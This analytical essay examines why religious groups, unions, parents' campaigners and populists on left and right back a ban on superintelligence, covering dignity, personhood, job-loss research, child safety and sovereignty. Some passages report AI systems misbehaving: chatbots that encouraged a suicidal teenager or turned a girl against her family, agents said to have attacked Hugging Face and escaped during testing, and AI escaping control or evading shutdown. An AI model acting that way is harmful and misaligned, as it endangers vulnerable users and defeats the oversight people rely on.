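In a comment that Hardin collected, Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, said that the pursuit of superintelligence threatens "the very foundations of our common humanity". She wants "human-centred AI that serves dignity and justice". Prince Harry said that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it". Neither mentions God, and neither argument requires belief in God. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 also begins from inherent dignity without giving a source for it, and the Vatican describes the human rights tradition as common ground.

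The secular version faces a difficulty that the religious one avoids, though the religious one persuades only people who share the belief. If people have dignity because they reason and make choices, a machine that reasons and chooses better would seem to have more of it, and a newborn baby less. Basing dignity on the ability to suffer would protect the baby, but it might also protect a machine. Anyone who bases it simply on being human has to explain why the species matters so much.

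Robinson and Harry don't choose between these positions, and we can't reasonably expect them to in a launch comment. They seem to differ slightly on whether a safe superintelligence would be acceptable. Robinson objects to the pursuit itself, which sounds closer to Moore's view. Harry says the test is "how wisely we steer", so he presumably thinks there is somewhere worth steering to.

### The charge of transhumanism

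Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Posthumanists expect such changes to alter people until they are no longer truly human. The Vatican rejects both views because they treat the body as an obstacle, while Christian teaching holds that body and soul together make up the person. Some people hope advanced AI will bring things that transhumanists and posthumanists also want, including much longer lives.

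In a comment that Hardin collected for the Declaration's launch, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accuses the technology industry and the federal government of pursuing a "transhumanist project" that would displace human beings and their families. Joe Allen, a writer who campaigns against transhumanism, makes a similar charge. The Declaration's preamble more carefully attributes the wish to alter or replace humanity to "an influential fringe".

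"Fringe" looks closer to the truth if the charge is about motives. A company that sells software to insurers may put clerks out of work without having any opinion about the human body, and Toscano's short statement gives no evidence that the whole industry, let alone the government, shares the ideology. But he may be talking about results. If machines take over most care, companionship and work, they will have supplanted much of family life, whether or not anyone planned it.

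An opponent of transhumanism would probably refuse even a safe superintelligence, because they object to people giving way to machines even peacefully. But banning superintelligence wouldn't stop transhumanism. Implants that enhance memory, or drugs that slow ageing, might need only narrow AI, or none. Toscano would need rules about those too. Moore is enthusiastic about AI that cures diseases, so the coalition would then have to decide where curing ends and enhancing begins.

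### The clause on personhood

Under the Declaration's principle on AI personhood, lawmakers must not grant AI systems legal personhood, and developers should not design systems that *deserve* personhood. Legal personhood lets something own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies have it, though they are not considered human beings.

Leo gave a practical reason for the first part in his October address. He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave the people they harm to confront "a faceless entity". If an AI system legally owned an investment firm and ruined its clients, the people who built it and profited from it could blame the system, which might have no money left and which no court could usefully send to prison. The Declaration separately says that AI must not act as a liability shield. Leo's reason doesn't depend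 on what the machine is like inside, so a Catholic and an atheist can both accept it.

The part about design is stranger, because it implies that somebody could build an AI that deserved to be treated as a person. The Vatican's teaching seems to rule this out, since it holds that AI is a tool people made and that no level of performance can turn it into a being made in God's image. A Catholic who accepts that teaching can still sign, because the rule forbids something she thinks is impossible.

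For someone who thinks that consciousness or the ability to suffer is what matters, the rule is a serious warning. Suppose a company built a machine that could suffer. The first part of the principle would require the law to deny it legal standing, which might wrong it, but granting it standing would bring back the problem of responsibility. The drafters avoid the choice by asking developers never to create such a machine. This seems sensible to me, but engineers couldn't easily obey it because people disagree about what would make a machine deserve personhood. Nobody can say which features to leave out, and a regulator would have nothing definite to test for.

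The personhood clause has no threshold of ability and no condition that would end it. A fairly limited system that could suffer might breach it, and a superintelligence might comply if a machine can outperform everybody without having any experiences. But some people will think that any mind able to do nearly everything a person does deserves to be treated as a person. On that view, the clause forbids superintelligence permanently, while the Future of Life Institute's other clause, on superintelligence, would lift its ban once its two conditions were met. The personhood clause uses "must not" for legal status and only "should not" for design, so the design part may be meant as an aspiration.

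### Invention as a vocation

Some believers would reject the claim that building a superior mind is immoral in itself. In Genesis, God puts human beings on earth to till it and keep it, and the Vatican describes technological progress as part of God's plan and a way for people to work with God in "perfecting the visible creation". Catholic News Agency (2025) reported that Pope Leo encouraged people who build AI in a message to a conference in Rome in November 2025. He wrote that developing AI must be "a profoundly ecclesial endeavor", meaning work for the whole Church, and urged its creators to "cultivate moral discernment". If ploughs and vaccines honour God, people who think a superior mind is immoral in itself have to explain why that invention is different.

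The Vatican answers that not every technical advance is real progress, and it counts autonomous weapons among those that aren't. So even if people have a calling to invent, that calling doesn't justify every invention, but this doesn't show that superintelligence is also a bad one.

A better answer starts from the human calling to create. Brookings' *Pope Leo's moral stance on AI could encourage greater oversight* quotes a December 2025 speech in which Leo said that human beings should be "co-workers in the work of creation, not merely passive consumers" of what AI generates. If inventing and discovering are part of people's purpose, a machine that did all of this work would take that part away, even if it were completely safe and the public were delighted with the results.

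Defenders of superintelligence can reply that people still play chess, although the programs on their phones beat them. They can also argue that if a person's worth doesn't depend on being the best, as the objectors believe, then neither does the value of her work. I think this is right about a good deal of human activity. A father who tells his daughter a story is not competing with better storytellers. The argument is less convincing for a medical researcher who spends her life looking for a cure because sick people need one. If a machine could find it in an afternoon, she could keep looking because she enjoys it, but she would no longer be helping anyone.

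## Job protection and child safety

The researcher in that example would lose the point of her work, and perhaps her salary too. Most people who worry about AI and jobs worry first about their salary, and the threat to it is software that employers can buy today. Parents who object to chatbots are also worried mainly about products already on sale. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so it isn't obvious why either group would support a ban on it.

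### What the unions signed

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute gave the Declaration its most carefully worded endorsement. In a supplement that the Future of Life Institute published with the Declaration, the Tech Institute supports the "spirit" of the principles and affirms the need for each of the five themes by title. The supplement never mentions superintelligence, so it takes no position on a ban.

The Tech Institute calls work "an essential element of human dignity", a claim absent from the 33 principles. A Catholic signatory might hesitate over this, since the Vatican insists that a person who can't work has as much worth as anyone else. The two views are compatible if the Tech Institute means that people need decent work to live with dignity, not that unemployed people have less worth.

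It also refuses to "concede to the notion that AI adoption is inevitable". Part of the point is that managers can choose not to install a system. The Tech Institute also thinks AI can't replace the knowledge and hands-on experience that many jobs require. MIRI's case for a ban rests on nearly the opposite belief, that nothing stops AI progress at the human level. If the unions are right about AI's limits, superintelligence may be far off and a ban on it matters less, but if MIRI is right, the unions' own remedies may not last.

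The Tech Institute proposes eight remedies. It wants stronger labour rights and wider collective bargaining, guardrails against harmful uses of AI at work, copyright protection, and a training system designed around workers. It also wants a formal voice for workers in AI research and development, transparency from those who deploy AI, government purchasing that sets a good example, and protection for civil rights and democracy. The guardrails come closest to a prohibition. The proposals on research and purchasing assume that companies will keep developing AI and governments will keep buying it. Ed Wytkind, the Tech Institute's interim executive director, said in an AFL-CIO press release that technological progress and human dignity "can and should advance together".

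The wider federation took the same position at its convention in Minneapolis in June 2026. According to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026), leaders spoke under a banner reading "AI should work for us" and attacked discriminatory algorithms, digital copies of performers and software that monitors staff. They passed a resolution telling politicians to choose between Big Tech and "responsible and careful technological change". They did not ask anyone to stop AI, and they rejected Sanders's proposed moratorium on new data centres, which construction workers want to build.

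The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) has the most detailed programme. In *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a resolution adopted in July 2026, the union demands a legally enforceable right to negotiate over the choice, introduction and monitoring of AI at work. It also wants protection for workers who refuse unsafe or untested systems, and a "tech tax" to pay for schools, pensions and retraining. None of the resolution's five sections mentions superintelligence. The union also trains teachers to use AI, through an academy that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic fund with $23 million, as AFT president Randi Weingarten acknowledges in *The Race Around AI*. Weingarten complains that bargaining is too slow. In an interview that the AFT published, she asked why the union should be "doing this contract by contract" when the issue is national.

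SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, has got further than most by bargaining. When agents showed interest in an AI-generated character called Tilly Norwood, the union said it opposed "the replacement of human performers by synthetics" (TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of 'AI Actors' Like Tilly Norwood*). Its 2026 contract with the studios lets producers use synthetic performers, but they must show that one would bring "significant additional value", and the union can negotiate over each planned use. Over 91 per cent of voting members approved the deal (TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*). The wording is open to dispute, since a producer might argue that a synthetic performer adds plenty of value by costing almost nothing.

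A few weeks after endorsing the Declaration, SAG-AFTRA also welcomed the Trump administration's plan for national AI policy. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’* reports that the union wants a federal law against unauthorised digital copies of people, and a market in which AI companies pay to license performances. Actors could profit from such a market. The same plan would stop states from making their own AI rules, which some parents in the coalition want them to do.

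Sanders describes a much larger threat in his Fox News article *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*. He starts with driverless taxis and lorries, moves on to factories, warehouses and offices, and then argues that the AI companies want to replace workers in general. He quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has called AI "a general labor substitute for humans", and OpenAI's charter, which describes its goal as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. That goal is close to the Statement's definition of superintelligence. A ban would therefore block the end point Sanders describes, but it would not stop the automation of taxis, lorries and a good part of office work.

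### Whether AI is already taking jobs

Sanders also cites a study by Stanford economists, but slightly misreports it. He writes that employment has declined 16 per cent for young workers in exposed jobs, meaning jobs made up of tasks that AI can do. That figure was the decline relative to less exposed young workers. The latest version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11 per cent in the most exposed occupations and risen by about 10 per cent in the others. Their employment in the most exposed occupations is now 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others.

 

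The gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers. The economists found no sign of widespread displacement across the economy. They say their findings are descriptive and do not prove cause. The gap shrinks once they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

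Other evidence also points to slower hiring. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) finds that American unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations because people take longer to find new jobs, not because they lose jobs faster. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that French employers have cut permanent hires of young people most sharply in exposed occupations. Yet French firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people in total as other firms do.

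*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in unemployment among recent American graduates, a group many people expected AI to hurt, in the summer of 2026. This was true compared with both earlier summers and older graduates, and counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking didn't change the result. These findings needn't contradict the Stanford study, because a graduate who hoped to be a programmer and now manages a shop is missing from the Stanford figures but counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's.

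Factors other than AI may also be hurting workers' job prospects. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, attribute roughly half of the fall in the American job-finding rate since mid-2023 to workers with little exposure to AI. AFSCME, which represents state and local government employees, complains in *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026) that officials short of money use the availability of AI tools "as an excuse" to cut jobs.

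Some workers gain when companies adopt AI. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses job records from 41 countries to compare foreign branches of companies that had adopted AI with similar branches of other companies. Junior staff became a smaller share of the workforce at the adopters, mainly because those companies hired additional senior staff.

There is decent evidence that AI is making it harder for some young people to start a career, but little evidence so far of mass unemployment. Bargaining, the unions' favourite remedy, protects people who already have jobs, so it doesn't help young people who were never hired. The AFT's tax-funded retraining might reach them. None of these studies concerns superintelligence or can show what much stronger systems would do. The job losses they measure come from AI that a ban on superintelligence would leave on the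 market.

### Sharing the gains

An economist might reply that unions should want the productivity and argue about who gets it. Several union leaders partly agree. Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, has pressed for a 32-hour week, and Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) notes that some AI enthusiasts like the idea too. Sanders wants a shorter week with no loss of pay. If AI lets a worker produce 25 per cent more per hour, 32 hours yield what 40 used to, and the company can pay the same weekly wage without its costs rising. But then the worker gets the whole gain, leaving nothing for lower prices or higher profits, and the company will not offer that voluntarily.

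Sharing work hours helps only while people are still needed for some of the work. If a machine does the entire job, the money has to come from taxes or ownership. The AFT proposes a tax, and Sanders wants a guarantee of housing, health care and education. Donald Trump has floated the idea that AI companies give the government shares and distribute the returns to the public. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, told Semafor that this had not "necessarily been our vision" of how the economy could work better. She agreed with her interviewer's suggestion that she cared less about the returns than about how people create them.

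The supplement's claim about dignity matters here because someone who wants a secure income could accept a superintelligence that did all the work, as long as they were reliably paid, but someone who believes that people need to work could not accept it at any level of pay.

Even people who want only the income from a job would lose bargaining power if companies no longer needed them. Auto workers can win a shorter week because the company can't build cars without them. A company that could do without them could outlast any strike, and Sanders points out that robots don't form unions. The gains could still be shared, but the former workers would have lost their main means of insisting on it. They would depend on politicians to tax the owners every year, against the wishes of the richest people in the country.

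Worry about jobs could also lead voters away from regulating AI. The political analyst Anton Leicht (*AI & Jobs*) expects Republicans to present the change in jobs as a trade, in which office workers lose and the builders of AI infrastructure gain. He suggests that politicians who want to help displaced workers might do better to move them into new jobs or insure them against the loss.

### How a chatbot could harm a child

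Campaigners describe the harm to children as a sequence. A child grows attached to a companion chatbot, an app that plays a friend, a lover or a fictional character. The chatbot is available all night and rarely disagrees. The child spends less time with friends and family, and real people can seem like hard work compared with a companion that never gets bored or needs anything back. As the child withdraws, fewer people are around to notice that something is wrong. If she becomes desperate, she tells the chatbot, which may play along instead of getting an adult, as a friend would.

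Parents most often cite the case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Orlando who died by suicide in 2024. He had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot for several hours a day, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Governor DeSantis renews warning of A.I. accessibility*. He had named it after a character from *Game of Thrones*, and WLRN (2025) reports that it encouraged him to "come home".

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and said she was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. He had confided in ChatGPT, a general assistant rather than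 a companion app. OpenAI denies responsibility.

*How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) quotes a parent who says ChatGPT told their teenage daughter "I love you" and convinced her to hate her family. Toscano and Stone also found in an app store companion apps rated for ages four and over, including one featuring an anime girl in a bikini.

These cases are good evidence that the sequence can happen, but we can't reliably estimate from them how often it does. Some teenagers who never use a chatbot kill themselves, and nobody counts the teenagers whom a chatbot persuaded to get help. In a study published in 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have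 led to heavier use, and none of them were children.

Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychologist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, makes a much stronger claim. She says evidence shows "again and again" that these interactions lead to suicidal, delusional and violent thoughts (Hardin (2026), in *Governor DeSantis Directs Florida State Agencies to Partner*). The announcement doesn't cite any of that evidence. Legislators don't need to wait for it to forbid a product from encouraging a child to die. The rate of harm matters more for broader restrictions, such as keeping every teenager off these apps.

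### The remedies parents want

The Declaration's clauses on children follow the sequence fairly closely. They forbid companies from exploiting children's emotional attachment, using flattery to cause compulsive use, or depriving children of experiences they need to develop. Under the Declaration, an AI system should identify itself as artificial and not claim experiences it lacks, and one that acts as a therapist should have a therapist's duties, including the duty to report danger.

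Testing before release is the remedy closest to the campaign's main demand. Max Tegmark argued for it beside Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, in March 2026. Drug companies run clinical trials, he said, and nobody in Tallahassee can sell a sandwich "until the inspector has checked the kitchen" (WFSU (2026)). A trial would catch a chatbot that often harms its users, but it would be less good at catching rare disasters. If 3,000 people tried a chatbot and none had a crisis, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, or 1,000 crises among a million users. Companies also change their chatbots often, so a trial's results may not apply to later versions.

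That is a reason to collect reports after release as well. In the same month DeSantis directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on a form that lets parents, teachers and others report harm from AI products to the state. The agencies will also help develop a course teaching crisis counsellors to recognise emotional dependency on chatbots. Hardin calls the partnership the first formal one of its kind between a governor's office and a leading AI safety organisation. The announcement cites the Declaration's principle against exploiting children but not its clause on superintelligence.

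DeSantis also wanted a law, an "AI Bill of Rights" that would stop companion chatbots from talking to minors without a parent's consent and make them remind users that they aren't human, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay. Under the Florida Senate's *CS for SB 482* (2026), companies that knowingly or recklessly broke the rules would face civil penalties and sometimes punitive damages. The bill cleared its first committee unanimously, but by early March the session was nearly over and DeSantis was trying to revive the bill (Tampa Bay 28's *With time running out, DeSantis revives push for AI protections*).

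Parental consent would not protect a child whose parents see no harm in the app, so others want an age limit. The AFT would ban companion chatbots for children until at least 16 and keep AI that pupils use directly out of elementary schools. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. Any such rule has to define a companion. A definition based on marketing would miss ChatGPT, while one based on capabilities might cover every chatbot that can hold a friendly conversation.

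The Declaration goes further than Florida's bill by calling for criminal penalties for executives responsible for "prohibited child-targeted systems". A rich company can budget for fines, but not for its executives going to prison. But the penalties would apply only if another law had already prohibited the system, and prosecutors would have to show that a particular executive was responsible for it.

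### The same harms under a perfect ban

Suppose every country bans superintelligence and enforces the ban perfectly. An insurance company buys an agent that reads claims, checks them against the policy, writes to customers and passes difficult cases to a person. It is as good as a competent clerk but worse than the best ones. The company has 100 claims clerks, and 15 leave every year. It stops replacing them. After three years it has 55 clerks without having sacked anybody, and 45 people who would have started a career there are looking for work elsewhere.

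The agent is legal under the Statement's definition, because good clerks outperform it. Sanders and Casar's Act sets a lower threshold. It would ban systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, so a lawyer might argue that it covers the agent. The company could avoid that argument by buying four narrow programs instead, one for each task, and the 45 jobs would still be lost. The new federal agency the Act creates would also have little reason to intervene, because it would look for dangerous abilities such as evading shutdown, and the agent follows instructions.

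Suppose a lonely 13-year-old in the same perfectly regulated world downloads a companion app. The app needs to hold a conversation, remember her secrets and flatter her, which chatbots could do before the Statement existed. Although it can't reliably do her maths homework, it could keep her up until three in the morning and agree with her that nobody else understands her.

A ban on superintelligence alone would leave most of the job losses and most of the harm to children in place. The two groups divide over whether a safe superintelligence would be acceptable. An insurance clerk would be no better off if the system that replaced her were safe, unless she cared only about income and trusted somebody to provide it. A parent whose main fear is her child's suicide might accept a safe superintelligence, because it might notice that the child was in danger sooner than a teacher would, and get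 help. A parent who wants her daughter to have human friends would object more strongly the better the machine became, since a kind and endlessly interesting companion would be harder to leave.

### Why they sign anyway

Unions and parents' groups sign partly because the organisers support them in return. The Future of Life Institute joined the AFL-CIO and the AFT in signing a letter, published by the Economic Policy Institute, that asked Congress to protect workers. The Future of Life Institute also works with Florida on chatbots, and in February it started an advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", on which it planned to spend up to $8 million (Hardin). A union or a parents' group gains a well-funded ally and gives up nothing it wanted to keep by accepting the clause on superintelligence. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that their members care about superintelligence.

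Some have a better reason than that. The Statement's context paragraph lists "human economic obsolescence" among its concerns, and this is the one outcome a union's usual methods can't handle. A union can negotiate over an AI agent that does a third of its members' work, because the employer still needs them for the rest. Once a machine does nearly all of the work better than they do, the union has no leverage. A union leader can think that eight policies are the right response to today's AI and also want to prevent AI that would make those policies ineffective.

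Sanders's article covers jobs, children, privacy and democracy before ending with the danger that AI smarter than people could escape human control. The risk of extinction is an additional reason for him, and his remedy for unemployment doesn't depend on it.

Parents' worries about child safety can lead them to oppose superintelligence because they distrust the companies building it. Companies gave children chatbots before finding out how the chatbots would affect them, and a mother who has seen this happen with a companion app has little reason to let the same industry do it with something far more powerful. She wants companies to show that a chatbot is safe before anyone uses it, and Russell wants the same rule for superintelligence. They have different systems in mind, though, and his proof of safety would not have to mention children.

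## National sovereignty and the power of technology companies

That mother's complaint is about how the companies have behaved. Populists on the right and the left go further and question the companies' authority to decide. A superintelligence would change work, war and government for everybody, and the people choosing to build it are a few executives and investors whom nobody elected. Populists argue that even if those few chose well, the decision belongs to a nation's people and their government.

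The sovereignty argument is only about who decides whether to build superintelligence. A government could take that decision away from the companies and then tell them to build it faster. Anyone who uses the argument to support a ban also needs a reason to think superintelligence shouldn't be built, usually a fear about jobs, children or loss of control.

### The complaint on the right

Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, warns of "technofeudalism". The American Conservative connects the word with the view that rich technology interests will use AI to subjugate ordinary Americans. Peasants depended on a lord's land and had no say in how he ran it, and workers and small businesses might come to depend on a few companies' models in the same way. Many conservatives who think like this also remember the towns that lost their factories to globalisation.

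Senator Josh Hawley has made opposition to AI increasingly central to his politics, but he is not asking for a ban. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote to congressional leaders. Their position follows directly from the sovereignty argument, because if the decision belongs to the government, officials need to see for themselves what the companies have built.

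Amy Kremer was an early organiser of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009, and now chairs Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns against AI companies. In Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, she said that Big Tech had "built a moat around the White House" and was now buying influence as far down as county commissions. "But what they cannot buy off is the people," she said. In August she announced a bus tour against data centres. *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'* (Parks, 2026) reports her argument that residents are subsidising wealthy corporations without having a voice. Voters can object to a data centre more easily than to a training run, because they can see a building the size of several football pitches and ask who approved it.

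Kremer is right that the industry spends heavily, but it has not bought everybody. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), by mid-October 2026 the fund was reporting no new donations for the quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn a further $25 million after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. The fund spent $8.2 million opposing one New York candidate, who lost, but the winner has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. (Transformer, which published the article, gets most of its money from a foundation that also funds AI safety groups.) These figures don't refute Kremer, because campaign spending is only the visible part of influence. There is also technology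 money on the other side. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave $3 million to help a candidate who supports AI safety laws, and someone who objects to companies buying politicians ought to object to that too.

### The complaint on the left

Sanders and Casar similarly object to companies judging the safety of their own products. Casar said voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. His objection to the companies' power is therefore tied to the danger Russell worries about. In his view, the companies have no right to impose on the public a risk they can't manage.

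Others on the left blame politicians as much as the companies. *Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI*, an opinion article by Stephanie Jordan and Mary Armas for In These Times, has a title close to the language of Kremer's speeches. Ralph Nader, who signed the Declaration, has argued since the 1960s that large corporations endanger the public and then capture the agencies meant to restrain them. That argument applies to superintelligence with little change.

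Ben Cumming, who runs communications at the Future of Life Institute, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was "the only issue" on which Bannon, Nader, Glenn Beck and Sanders were "fighting for the same thing".

### Who counts as an oligarch

Sanders toured the country in 2025 under the slogan "Fighting Oligarchy", and Bannon uses the word "oligarchs" too. Both mostly mean the owners and chief executives of the largest technology companies. Both say these people are unelected, spend money to get favorable laws, and are running an experiment on a public that never agreed to it.

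Sanders and the right mean different things by "oligarch." Sanders means someone rich enough to buy political power, so his remedies include taxes, guaranteed public services and a shorter working week. The right is more concerned with loyalty and accountability to the nation. In a May 2026 letter to Trump, Humans First complained that some firms had discussed selling their most capable systems to countries with different values, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. A company could answer that complaint by selling only to Americans, but this would not address Sanders's concern about its owner's wealth.

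If a billionaire gave the Pentagon unrestricted use of his company's models, sold nothing to China and donated to Trump's candidates, Sanders would still call him an oligarch. Many people on the right would criticize him much less, although Bannon, who has warned about job losses for more than a year, might still object to his products' effect on workers.

The two sides also disagree about Trump. Kremer describes a moat that people with money have put around the president, cutting him off from his own supporters. Her strategy is to reach him, because "I know the president can be moved on issues." Someone on the left is more likely to see Trump, a billionaire who promotes the industry, as one of the people responsible for the moat.

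### Companies, rival states and international bodies

People can assert sovereignty against companies, against rival states, or against international bodies, and each leads to a different AI policy.

Asserting national sovereignty against technology companies means regulating them, while asserting it against rival states usually means building AI faster than they do or stopping them from catching up. Some measures do both. For example, a ban on selling advanced AI chips to China would restrain China and cost an American company money. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and signed the Humans First letter, has urged Trump to stop these sales and to reject any federal rules that give Big Tech unlimited power.

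Asserting sovereignty against international bodies leads to a different policy again. On 22 September 2026, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (fuller text in Borenstein (2026), *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). He said the people warning about AI were the same ones who had wrongly predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Borenstein points out that the UN report Trump seemed to have in mind made no such prediction.

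The UN's leaders had asked for fairly mild measures. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", more safeguards, and a rule that machines must never make life-and-death decisions. Leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, had called for binding safety measures. The United States and China both declined to support the idea (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

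Trump's objection remains a problem for anyone who wants a worldwide halt. A ban that applied only in the United States would leave every other country free to build superintelligence, which is why Soares and Yudkowsky want an international ban and why the Act would make it US policy to seek international agreements. But Americans could be sure that China was complying only if someone could check, and China would want the same assurance about the United States. People who question Sam Altman's right to make decisions about superintelligence can reasonably question a foreign inspector's right to make them too.

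A treaty is a reasonable answer to Trump's objection, because a government that signs one is using its sovereignty and can withdraw. In 1987 Ronald Reagan signed a missile treaty that let Soviet inspectors visit American sites, and few conservatives now consider that surrender. Trump's objection is therefore stronger against a permanent world regulator than against a deal between Washington and Beijing. Steinhauser, who is not a globalist, called in September for an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement between Trump and Xi Jinping, though Sanders and Bannon disagree about China.

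It probably didn't help that the industry took the other side. The day after Trump's speech, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were due to brief the UN Security Council, at a session France had organised on malicious use and loss of control. An OpenAI spokesperson said Altman would stress international cooperation. To a populist who distrusts both the companies and the UN, this can look like members of one elite talking to each other. In a post on 14 September, Trump had asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The AI leaders might be frightened, or they might expect to help write rules that they can afford and smaller rivals can't. People who suspect their motives don't all want the same policy. Trump wants light regulation, while Kremer wants a government veto.

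### "Whoever wins superintelligence wins"

Trump's other argument in the speech was about rival states. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, adding that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". He was using "superintelligence" differently from the Statement. According to Roll Call, he now says it instead of "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" makes it "sound fake". Anyone who uses the word his way will hear a call to ban superintelligence as a call to ban all AI.

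The race argument still has some force. If China would build superintelligence regardless, an American ban would only decide who gets it first, and someone who hates the idea of rule by OpenAI would probably hate rule by Beijing more. But that assumes that the rival won't stop and that the winner will control what it has built. On the first point, Trump posted that Xi had just announced he would do nothing to stand in AI's way. On the second, Trump has called the threat of losing control a "hoax" and said that the only safeguard AI needs is a "high IQ" president. If Russell's fears are justified, the first country to build superintelligence won't be able to control it, so being first wouldn't help.

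The belief that the nation must win the AI race is also hard to combine with the complaint about companies. If the nation's future depends on winning, the companies in the race become too valuable to restrain. *The American Conservative* says that the technology optimists with the most influence on Trump tend to treat the interests of the biggest AI companies as America's own. A populist who accepts the race has to find a way to restrain those companies without slowing them down.

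### What Humans First has asked for

Humans First has tried to do roughly that. More than 60 of Trump's allies signed its letter to him, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published on 18 May. They included Bannon, Kremer, Steinhauser, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and around three dozen church leaders. They asked for an executive order requiring companies to submit potentially dangerous frontier models for testing and government approval before deploying them.

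The letter said, "We know that we cannot trust these companies to police themselves" (Washington Examiner, *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*, 2026). It compared powerful AI to nuclear materials and aircraft, which the government already controls or certifies, and attacked "unelected elites" for experimenting on the public. It also said America should lead the world in AI innovation (WCBM, *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*).

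This falls short of a prohibition. Aviation regulators certify aircraft so that people can fly in them, and a model that passed would likewise go on sale. The letter's demand also applies only at deployment, so a company could build and test whatever it likes beforehand. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped during testing. The letter would give the decision to the executive branch, without requiring the scientific consensus or public buy-in that the Statement does. Bannon signed both texts, which is consistent if he sees approval as a first step.

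The White House has taken steps toward overseeing AI companies, but they still don't need anyone's permission to release a model. In June, Trump signed an order asking companies to share new models with the government for up to 30 days before release. Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* reports that this is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute welcomed the direction and asked for a mandatory review that could block a release. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the administration set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence. At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a report on the risks from AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

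That month Humans First also published an "America First AI Policy" platform, which proposed export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026). There are ordinary security reasons for both. In the week of the platform's release, Transformer reported that the FBI had arrested a Saudi national accused of spying on OpenAI. But the measures target rival states and foreign workers, and neither would stop an American company from building superintelligence in the United States. If they widened America's lead over China, they might help someone build it there first. Visa limits could instead slow American laboratories by depriving them of researchers, but that would not prohibit their work.

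Some of this group will not go as far as the Act. When Sanders and Casar unveiled it, Steinhauser said they deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that his organisation preferred "a more measured approach". The Act would require companies to get a new federal department's approval before deploying advanced models to the public, which is close to what the letter asked for. But it would also require them to submit plans before they start development, and it would ban superintelligence outright. Left and right come closest to agreement on government approval, which is a weaker demand than the one in the Statement.

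### A government superintelligence

If the United States government built a superintelligence that was safe in Russell's sense and did exactly what the government asked, no unelected billionaire would control it. Would that satisfy people who object to the power of technology companies?

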